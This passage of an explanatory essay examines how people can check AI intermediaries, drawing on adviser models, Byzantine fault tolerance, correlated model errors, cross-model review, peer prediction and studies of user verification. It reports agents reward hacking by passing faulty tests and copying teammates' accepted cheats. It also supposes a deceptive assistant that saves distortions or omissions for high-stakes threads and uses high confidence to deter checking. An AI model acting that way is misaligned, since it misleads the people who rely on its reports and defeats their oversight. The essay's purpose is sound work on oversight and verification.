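Ada could also try to ensure that Ruth always has more to lose later. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related problem in which an adviser doesn't know whether the person receiving the advice shares his aims. If their aims may differ a lot, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and moves to larger ones, which gives a biased person a reason to behave well early. Ada might similarly trust Ruth with a few tonnes this year and more next year. But this leaves the largest stakes until the end, when Ruth no longer has a bigger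 decision ahead that gives her a reason to be honest.

If an AI system slants its summaries by accident, and just as strongly on small matters as on large ones, checks on small matters will reveal the slant. But if those checks find nothing, the manager still can't tell from them whether the system is saving a deliberate distortion for a large matter.

She can get more from her checks by concentrating them on what matters. Suppose she has time to check 50 of 1,000 summaries, and ten of the 1,000 concern decisions that could seriously hurt the firm. If she checks all ten and picks the other 40 at random, she will catch any distortion in the ten, as long as her checks work. Her chance of catching at least one of twenty distortions among the rest is 56%, compared with 64% if she picked all 50 at random. However, she has to know which ten matter, and she may be relying on the assistant's summaries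 for that. She could also ask a colleague to send a fake objection to a large contract and see whether the summary mentions it. This tests the assistant on an important matter, as long as it can't tell that the objection is fake.

### Two advisers with something to gain

Even if Ada can't check Ruth's claims, she can ask someone else who knows the market, though that person may also have something to gain. With one adviser, the standard result is that Ada learns only part of the truth unless she and the adviser want exactly the same thing, and that she learns less the more their interests differ.

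Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) considers someone who consults two biased advisers in turn. Both advisers know the truth, and the person they advise can't check what they say. Suppose the cider makers will take 100 tonnes of apples this autumn, but Ruth tells Ada they will take 120. Ruth and Sam, the rival dealer, both earn more when Ada picks more, so Sam has no reason to correct Ruth. In the model, consulting a second adviser biased in the same direction never helps.

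Consulting a second adviser with the opposite bias always helps. A juice maker who wants the same apples would prefer Ada to pick fewer for cider, and so has reason to challenge Ruth's exaggeration. But Ada still can't get the whole truth from one round of advice. If Ruth says 100 and the juice maker says 80, either could be lying in the direction that suits them. Krishna and Morgan show that the whole truth can come out in a longer debate, in which the first adviser may reply to the second.

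So someone choosing a second source should consider its interests as well as its knowledge. A second shopping agent may have data on every product on the market, but if its operator takes payments from the same sellers as the first, it will probably favor them too. A rival seller's agent would be more biased, but possibly more useful because it would favor a different seller.

A second source is more useful when a decision has several parts. Suppose a firm's director has to choose a budget and a launch date for a new product. The head of marketing wants a bigger budget than is best for the firm, but has no reason to prefer the wrong date. The chief engineer wants a later launch than is best, but has no stake in the budget. If the director follows marketing's advice on the date and engineering's advice on the budget, neither gains by lying, however much extra money marketing wants.

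Most advisers probably want to change more than one thing. The director can then try to let each adviser influence only a trade-off on which that adviser has nothing to gain. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that with more than one dimension of uncertainty, two advisers can nearly always reveal everything, however strongly their interests conflict with the director's. Lai, Lim and Wang, in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, say this result gives advisers a strategic reason to specialise, even if they are all equally well informed.

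To use this result, the director has to know what each adviser wants. She can probably guess what marketing wants, but a manager who doesn't know which way her mail assistant is biased can't tell which questions are safe to ask it. If two honest advisers each misjudge the market slightly, their reports will also differ, so the director can't treat every disagreement as evidence of a lie.

A second source can even leave the manager knowing less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that this can happen when disclosing verifiable information is a burden to the people who disclose it. Each source may then disclose less because it expects others to disclose more. For example, a colleague who objects to a plan may not bother to tell the manager in person if he expects the mail assistant to tell her. When the burden instead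 falls on people who hide or falsify information, each source may reveal more because the others do.

### How many separate routes?

Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem in which motives don't matter. Some members of a network are faulty and may alter, block or invent messages, and the others don't know which. Lamport, Shostak and Pease called one form of this the Byzantine Generals Problem.

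Suppose Ben wants to tell Ada that he needs 40 tonnes of apples. He can't reach her directly, so he gives the message to both Ruth and Sam, and Ada knows that at most one of them would change it. Ruth tells her 40, and Sam tells her 30. Ada can see that one of them is lying. But if Ben had asked for 30 and Ruth were the liar, Ada could have heard the same two reports. Any rule she uses would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

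Ada can settle the matter if Ben also sends the message through a third person, Tess, who tells her 40. If 40 were false, both Ruth and Tess would be lying, and Ada knows that at most one person is.

The same reasoning works for more liars. If up to *f* routes may deliver false reports, Ada needs *f* + 1 routes to be sure of noticing a false report, because at least one route will deliver the true message, which will conflict with it. She needs 2*f* + 1 routes to be sure of recovering the message, because at least *f* + 1 reports will then be true and at most *f* can be false. In *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, Dolev (1981) therefore has the receiver accept a value once *f* + 1 separate routes agree on it.

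| Routes that may lie | Routes needed to notice a false report | Routes needed to recover the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 |

*The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) extends this to whole networks whose members all have to agree. Agreement can be guaranteed only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty and the number of faulty members is less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. If everything between two groups passes through Ruth and Sam, the connectivity is at most 2, so a single liar is enough to prevent guaranteed agreement.

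The limit of one third is needed because the original sender may be lying too. Suppose Ben tells Ada that he needs 40 tonnes, but Cleo, the other cider maker, says he told her 30. Ada can't tell whether Ben gave them different figures or Cleo is misreporting what she heard. So three people can't cope with one liar, but four can if they compare what they heard. Similarly, a mail assistant's user can check the summary against the original thread, but that won't tell her whether her colleague's email was true.

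Ben may also want to keep his order secret from the people who carry it. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (Dolev, Dwork and colleagues, 1993) shows how to do this and still make sure the right message arrives. If one carrier is dishonest, three routes are still enough as long as Ada and Ben can send messages back and forth. If Ben has to send everything in one go, he needs four.

Fewer routes are enough if the carriers can only block messages. If an enemy can cut *f* routes, the sender needs only *f* + 1, because any message that gets through is genuine. In lecture slides, the cryptographer Desmedt traces the problem of blocked routes to the First World War, when a cable ship pulled up Germany's overseas telegraph cables from the bed of the North Sea.

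A digital signature can put Ada in this easier position. If Ben signs his message in a way that nobody can forge, Ruth can refuse to deliver it, but she can't change 40 to 30 without Ada noticing. Two routes are then enough if only one carrier is dishonest. A signature doesn't protect a summary, because it covers only Ben's exact words. An assistant that quotes the crucial sentence and includes the signed original would give its user some of this protection, but it could still choose a misleading sentence.

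Ada also has to count routes rather than reports. If she hears 40 from fifty people who all heard it from Ruth, she has one source. In Dolev's method, each honest member who passes on a message adds the name of whoever it came from. A liar can remove its own name, but the next honest member will put it back, so every false copy carries the name of at least one liar. The receiver then looks for *f* + 1 copies, no two of which have a name in common. A false message may well arrive in more copies than the true one, but it can't meet this test unless there are more than *f* liars.

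This depends on knowing how many liars there could be, which Ada can't learn from the reports. In Dolev's example, a member receives a message that differs from what everyone else in the network received. The sender looks guilty, but the sender and the receiver may be the only honest members. If Ruth and Tess had both changed Ben's 30 to 40, Ada would have believed them and blamed Sam, who was telling the truth.

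Ada can therefore know that somebody lied without knowing who did. If she stopped dealing with both dealers whenever their reports conflicted, she would punish an honest one every time the other lied. Sam could even lie on purpose to ruin Ruth, if he had less to lose than she did. Identifying the liar isn't always enough, either. If Ada had no other source and learned that Ruth had changed Ben's figure, she would know that 40 was wrong but not how many tonnes to pick.

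A manager whose two mail assistants disagree is often better off than Ada, because she can read the original thread. She doesn't need to know beforehand which assistant is right, since their disagreements show her which threads to check. If they disagree about one thread in ten, she can settle every conflict by reading a tenth of the originals. But she won't find any distortion that both assistants make in the same way.

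### When sources fail together

Two sources make the same mistake more often if something connects them. Suppose each of the manager's assistants misses an important objection 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time, and comparing them reveals the objection whenever only one misses it. Now suppose that in 5% of threads, something about the wording makes both assistants miss the objection, and that their other mistakes are independent. Each still misses 10% overall, but both now miss it 5.3% of the time. With eight more assistants that have the same weakness, all ten would still miss it about 5% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all ten would almost never miss the same objection.

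The number of liars Ada can guard against also depends on whether her sources are independent. Three routes protect her against one liar, but if Ruth secretly owns Tess's business, one dishonest person controls two of them. Sources can also share a motive without sharing an owner, as the officials may have done when they sent Kangxi damning letters about his heir. People who have never met can repeat the same error if they all read it in the same newspaper, and two AI models trained on much the same text could make the same errors for a similar reason.

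Even the calculation for random checks assumes that the manager's failures to notice distortions are independent. When she noticed half of the distortions she checked, her chance of catching at least one of twenty was 40%, because missing one didn't make her more likely to miss the next. But if the assistant always slants its summaries in favour of a plan she already likes, she may miss the slant in every thread she reads. If she is equally likely to miss it every time she checks or notice it every time, her chance of catching at least one of the twenty falls to 32%.

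## Are AI systems independent enough to check one another?

The easiest way to check an AI system is usually to ask another one. A second assistant could read every email thread behind a manager's summaries in minutes, while a colleague would need days. But this helps only if the second assistant notices what the first one misses. Researchers have measured how much models' mistakes overlap, mostly by giving many models the same questions.

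### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time.

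This 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often the second model errs when the first does. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. The second model then errs on half of the first one's mistakes. If it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those 50 cases, it repeats 30 of the first model's 100 mistakes. Comparing the two sets of answers would reveal the other 70.

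Kim and colleagues also report a figure more useful to someone comparing answers. When at least one of two models got a HELM question wrong, both gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. They disagreed the other 76% of the time, so a user would have known that at least one answer was wrong, but not which model to believe.

The more accurate two models are, the more their mistakes overlap. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both err. They share a wrong answer on about 32% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but comparing it with another accurate model reveals a smaller share of them. This may be partly because accurate models fail mostly on questions with one tempting wrong option. Mistakes in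 the answer key would also make accurate models appear to fail together.

Adding more models doesn't remove the overlap in their errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong, or 5.2%. Chen had predicted about 2.3% from how often each pair of models failed together. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the 17, but Chen also proves that the failure rates of pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together.

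For example, suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair shares exactly one mistake. All three might fail on the same question and each fail alone on one other question. Or each pair could fail together on a different question. The overlap between pairs is the same in both cases, but only in the second does every question get a correct answer from at least one model.

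Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effective votes is

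*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder. The actual majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings.

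A single model can still be an accurate checker when it looks for something specific in a long document. In Peng, Qi and colleagues' *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), models decided whether research reports and records of coding work met particular requirements. The best scores were 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding records, compared with averages of 94.5% and 90.5% for human annotators and 50% for guessing. Checking a summary against a forty-email thread is more like this task than like a multiple-choice test, so the results are encouraging for the manager. But high accuracy doesn't show that two models' remaining mistakes are independent.

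### What a second reviewer adds

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and planted five errors in each. In 900 review sessions, Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google then looked for the 150 errors.

One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Claude's reviews varied widely, from 56 errors found in the first round to 29 in the third. But every pairing of a Claude round with a GPT-5.4 round found more errors than any pairing of two Claude rounds. The software that matched the reviewers' findings to Korean descriptions of the errors may have given Claude too little credit, because many of its reviews were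 in English.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was different from Claude or because it was a better reviewer. In the pieces where no session failed, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude wrote all the work, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.4 would lose its advantage when reviewing its own. Being different wasn't enough by itself, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude.

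*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations. It had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to medical questions about images. All six accepted their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes. A reviewer's general leniency can't explain this difference, because the same reviewer judged both sets of mistakes. Users who ask a chatbot to check its own answers are therefore likely to miss more mistakes than if they asked an equally capable model from another family.

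Song's planted errors are also easier to study than deliberate deception, because they don't depend on who will review the work. The mixed pair missed 65 of the 150, and a deceptive intermediary could limit itself to similar distortions if it could identify them. It could also leave out an objection. A reviewer who sees only the summary can't notice the omission, so the second model needs the original thread.

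False alarms reduce the time that a second model saves. Fewer than a third of the problems that Claude and GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had planted, but someone would still have to check each one.

### Where the overlap comes from

Models can share mistakes because they learned from the same text. If hundreds of websites copied the wrong date for a battle, models from several developers could all have learned it. Developers rarely publish full lists of their training data, so the size of this effect is hard to measure. Chen's results suggest that switching to another developer's model removes only a little of the overlap in errors. On a mixture of tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. Shared training data could explain much of the remaining correlation,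 but so could questions that are hard for any model.

Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer also raised the rate of matching wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. Models from different companies can also have a lot in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A shared developer probably matters more for deliberate distortion than for accidental errors, since a company that slants one assistant to favour its own products could slant its others too.

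AI search engines can also depend on the same web pages, though they usually don't seem to. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) found that, of 528 pages four AI search engines cited on one day in June, 509 appeared in only one engine's answers. But on obscure subjects there may be only one page to find. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues published posts about a concept they had made up. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search platforms cited the posts, although the sites these platforms cite most often overlap very little.

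Other hoaxes have had similar results. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and two Google services were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all treated an invented illness, bixonimania, as real in 2024. A user who asked all three would have received answers that relied on the same source.

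### When one model sees what another has done

Models that would have made mistakes independently can also start making them together once they see each other's conclusions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules barred agents from writing code just to pass a particular test and required them to report any task they couldn't complete.

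When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by making their code pass a faulty test. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Of these, 94% cheated when the record showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 4% cheated when it showed only honest work. All these agents used one OpenAI model. Other models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials.

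In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer using the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model can evidently check other instances of itself well when the rule is clear and the violation is visible in the code. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, even though the reviewer had nearly always marked it as rejected.

The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat before the system had ruled on the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. They may also copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

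The agents were deciding how to act and weren't asked whether a teammate's report was true, so the 94% doesn't measure how often a second mail assistant would adopt the first one's mistake. Song describes a small earlier pilot closer to this case, in which AI reviewers who could see earlier reviewers' conclusions only confirmed them. The manager can avoid this problem with almost no extra effort by having the second assistant list the objections in a thread before it sees the first assistant's summary.

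### Scoring honesty without knowing the truth

If two assistants have worked separately, their answers can provide evidence about honesty even when nobody knows the right answer. Economists developed a technique for this called peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict what somebody else will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

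Suppose assistants A and B each list the objections in a thread, and B's list says that Priya objected to the cost. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely B was to write this, first without seeing A's list and then after reading it. A's score is

ln P(*b* | *a*) − ln P(*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two assistants' answers. If A also mentions Priya's objection, the expert's estimate might rise from 10% to 60%, giving A a score of ln 6, or about 1.8. If A claims that everybody agreed, the estimate might fall to 5%, giving A a score of about −0.7. The expert doesn't need to know whether Priya objected.

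In theory, if the models and the expert start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can expect to raise its score by lying while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that this still holds approximately when beliefs differ, as long as there are enough models and experts with a wide range of beliefs.

They also tested the method on about 37,000 questions. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to give deceptive answers. Further training with peer prediction scores then restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Small models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert. A weaker expert may do better because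 it can't work out the answer alone, so a helpful or misleading answer changes its prediction more.

Peer prediction is less reliable when several models deceive together. The proofs cover a single model that lies while the others are honest. In one test with four models, the deceptive ones outscored the honest ones once they made up at least half the group, although honest models often still scored higher when the expert was smaller. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

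An honest mistake can score well too, if both assistants make it. When both take a sarcastic "great idea" for agreement, each one's answer helps to predict the other's. The scores encourage honesty only if somebody uses them to train the assistants or to choose between products, and an operator that profits from distortion has little reason to do either.

### When another model is enough

A second model is most useful for routine material that nobody would otherwise check. It should be at least as capable as the first and preferably come from another developer. It also needs the original document and should reach its own conclusion before seeing the first model's. The manager can then read the threads where the two disagree.

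Whether she should also read threads on which the two assistants agree depends on how much a shared mistake would cost. Suppose the first assistant leaves out an important objection in 1% of threads, and the second misses a third of those. Both then miss an important objection in about one thread in 300. If reading a thread costs her £30 of time, it is worth reading when an omission would cost the firm more than £9,000. If an omission would cost £300, she would spend £30 to avoid an average loss of £1.

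This calculation assumes that omissions are accidental. A deceptive assistant could save its omissions for the threads where the most money is at stake, so she should read the thread behind a large contract herself, even if several models agree about it.

Readers can check a claim from the web by opening the cited page and finding out who wrote it and how they know. AI can help with the search. Mike Caulfield, an expert on information literacy, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he needs new sources outside his field (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). If a model leads him to a hospital's own records, he can check them without trusting the model.

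Sometimes there is no document to read, or the manager can't understand it. If she wants to know whether an engineer has doubts he never put in an email, she has to ask him. If an AI system is negotiating for her in Turkish, she needs a Turkish speaker to check at least the most important clauses. Whoever she asks should have information of their own, because a colleague who has only read the same AI summary is no more independent than a second copy of the assistant.

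## Do people check what an AI intermediary tells them?

A search summary is one of the easiest AI outputs to check, because Google puts links to its sources beside it, but few readers follow them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to have it recorded in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. When they visited a page with a summary, they clicked on one of its sources only 1% of the time.

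They also clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. These clicks matter because people can discover a mistake by accident. Somebody who opens two pages about a medicine, for example, may notice that one contradicts the summary.

The comparison between 8% and 15% isn't quite fair, because Google shows summaries mostly for longer searches and questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap remained after allowing for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits.

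A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension, which hid Google's AI summaries from some of them for two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't, a reduction of about 38%. Agarwal (2026) reports a reduction of 39.8% in a later version of the results.

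People leave chatbots even less often. A study by Shi, Zhu and Gu of Bocconi University, described by PPC Land, used browsing records from American households between October 2024 and July 2025. Only 5.2% of ChatGPT conversations led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The gap was almost as large within households that used both. As far as the researchers could tell, about three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link out of it in those ten months.

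Readers don't always ignore sources, though. In autumn 2024, The Washington Post added AI answers to its website's search page for some readers but not others. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 37,561 readers and found that the AI answers raised the share of searches followed by a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points. These readers had presumably come to the site to read articles, while many people who use Google only want a quick fact.

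Lee and colleagues also point out that a reader may click on an article to verify the answer, get more detail or fill a gap. Someone who doesn't click may be satisfied or may have given up. The share who click to check a summary could therefore be less than 1%, although some people check in other ways.

### What people say they do

People report much more checking than these records show. In a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, about a third said they always or often click through from AI answers to the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in a British study for a publishers' association, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary.

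*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Nearly 95% said they verified some responses but not all. Another 39 people said they never verified any, and 14 said they always did.

These figures are partly compatible with Pew's, because the surveys count people and Pew counted visits. Somebody who checks one answer a month can truthfully say they verify some responses. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose 100 people each see 20 summaries a month, and 33 of them click on a source in one summary out of five, which hardly counts as often. Even if nobody else clicks, that is 132 clicks from 2,000 summaries, or 6.6%, which is still above the rate Pew found.

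Some people may remember checking something important and forget the many times they didn't. The British participants were also predicting what they would do, and it takes no effort to predict a click. Pew's method could have missed some clicks too, since it covered only the first three sources in each summary and only the next page a person opened.

People also check without using the links an AI system gives them. In Warren and colleagues' survey, the most common method was to look up more information online. Reviewing the AI system's sources was also common, while few people compared several chatbots or asked a chatbot how confident it was. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded every page that participants opened in an experiment with a chatbot that gave links (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026). The chatbot's links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Most of those who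 checked found their own sources, which is sensible if they suspected that the chatbot's links were selected to support its answer.

This makes Pew's 1% a poor estimate of how often people check anything, but it still shows that links beside an answer do little by themselves to make people check it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found higher rates for chatbots, in a study whose users knew they were taking part. ChatGPT's users, who checked the most, hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. Users were satisfied even with systems that gave less accurate references.

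### Does suspicion make people check?

In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who trusted AI answers were more likely to say they clicked through than people who distrusted them, even though distrust might seem a reason to check more.

One possible reason is that people who distrust an AI answer often scroll past it to the ordinary results, so they have no reason to open its sources. People who trust the answer may click because they want to read more about something they already believe. Clicking could also increase people's trust in the system, if they open a few sources and find that they support the answers.

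In the British study, about a third of people felt no need to click through if they completely distrusted the source, and about the same share felt no need if they completely trusted it. This may be partly because people weigh the effort of checking against what they could learn.

For example, a mail assistant tells a manager that a supplier has agreed to a deadline. She thinks this is true with probability *p*. If she is wrong about it, she loses an amount *V*, and reading the thread costs her *c*. Without reading it, she will believe the summary if *p* is above one half and assume the opposite if it is below. Her chance of being wrong is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so reading the thread is worthwhile only if

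min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*

If a mistake would cost £200 and reading the thread would cost £30 of her time, she should check only when *p* is between 15% and 85%. She doesn't need the thread at 95%, when she accepts the summary, or at 5%, when she plans as if the supplier had refused. Growing suspicion would therefore make her check more for a while and then less. If a mistake would cost £2,000, she should check whenever *p* is between 1.5% and 98.5%, so the stakes can matter more than her opinion of the assistant. Among Warren and colleagues' respondents, 39% gave a similar reason, saying they double-checked important or high-stakes subjects.

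This calculation works for a question with two possible answers. If the manager distrusts a summary of a proposal, assuming the opposite doesn't tell her what was proposed. She has to read the thread or ask a colleague, and if she does that every time, she is bypassing the assistant rather than verifying it. A survey that asks only whether people click an AI answer's sources would count her as not checking.

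Yazan and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions while shown a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was right on about half of the questions, and participants earned more for correct answers. They could keep talking to the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary web page and more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot, which is a weak check if the chatbot is unreliable.

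This result may be compatible with the Reuters Institute's, although it looks like the opposite. The participants had to give an answer, so those who distrusted the chatbot couldn't scroll past it. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that distrust came before the checking. People who looked things up would have found that the chatbot was often wrong, and this may have lowered their trust.

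Participants in the study were about as likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Checking varied mainly from person to person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for every question and 63 never opened one. An average rate of checking can therefore describe very few people. If half of an assistant's users check everything and half check nothing, a distortion could keep reaching the second half for years, even if the first half discovers it quickly.

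Frequent users of an AI service may be less likely to check what it tells them. Reeves reports that almost 40% of daily users of AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, got everything they wanted without leaving it, compared with around a quarter of people who used it about once a month. People may stop checking as they get used to a service, or those who never wanted to check may be the ones who use it every day.

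### When checking doesn't help

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 87% of participants used at least one tool that could have helped them check, including people who only asked the same chatbot more questions. About 72% opened at least one outside page. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary life, because every question came with a search button and many recruits dropped out when they learned they had to install tracking software.

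Even so, visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate, perhaps partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which websites disagree. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A 2001 study showed that bottlenose dolphins could, but a later study of Asian elephants became better known, and many websites credit the elephants. A participant who got the answer "elephants" from the chatbot and then found it on a website would feel reassured, even though both were wrong. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

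A warm tone also seemed to make people more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a version that praised their questions and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high as with the neutral version. The evidence is modest, because warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, so if the effect is real, most people didn't realise that its tone was influencing them.

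Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of help lets people check an AI system's work effectively. They gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each fact in a keyword search, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI model.

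The three groups judged a similar share of facts correctly, but those with AI explanations accepted many more of the facts as true. From these two figures we can work out roughly how many errors each group caught. Let *A* be the share of facts that people judged correctly, *P* the share that they accepted, and *d* the share of wrong facts that they rejected. True facts that people accept count towards both *A* and *P*, so they cancel out when we subtract:

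*A* − *P* = 0.3*d* − 0.3(1 − *d*)

This gives *d* = 1/2 + (*A* − *P*)/0.6.

| Help with checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Accepted as true | Errors caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 86.5% | 40% |

People with AI explanations were the fastest and missed more than half of the errors, yet they felt as confident in their judgements as the other groups did. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these misses because most of the facts were true, and this group accepted nearly all the true ones.

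Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each fact, but they had instructed the model that wrote the explanations to justify the fact whether or not it was true. It sometimes objected anyway. The result is therefore better evidence about an assistant that defends its own distortions than about an honest reviewer. A manager who asks her assistant why it wrote something could easily get the same kind of defense.

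The three paragraphs look like the best compromise for simple facts. For lists and summaries, people did best with the full article, although its small advantage over the paragraphs may be due to chance. People who saw only the paragraphs also rejected more true facts, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. They would probably have done worse if a dishonest assistant had picked the paragraphs.

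### Would people notice a distortion?

People who don't check could still notice that an answer looks wrong. Warren and colleagues tested this with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, and had to look at it for at least 30 seconds. Half of the possible answers contained serious mistakes. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, another gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high, and the physics answer multiplied a force by a mass instead of dividing.

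Participants could barely tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of the correct answers at 3.78 on average and that of the wrong ones at 3.63.

Many of the screenshots also had a factuality indicator, meant to help people judge the answer. Some indicators showed sources, and others labelled the chatbot's confidence as high or low. The researchers assigned the confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right. Answers with a high-confidence label got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those with a low-confidence label got 3.62. This difference was about as large as the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers.

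A confidence label can also lead people to skip checking. In interviews that Warren and colleagues held before the experiment, one person took high confidence to mean that the AI system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. An intermediary could therefore avoid checks by expressing high confidence in the claims it had distorted.

Among participants who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale when they learned that the answer was wrong. Indifference to accuracy therefore doesn't explain the small difference in ratings beforehand. The artificial task may partly explain it, since the questions weren't the participants' own and they had no particular reason to look anything up. Someone about to take the drug might have been more careful.

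People notice some mistakes in ordinary use. About 80% of respondents in Warren and colleagues' survey remembered getting at least one false or inaccurate response in the past month, although a third of that group said it happened rarely. We would need to know how many mistakes they received to work out what share they noticed.

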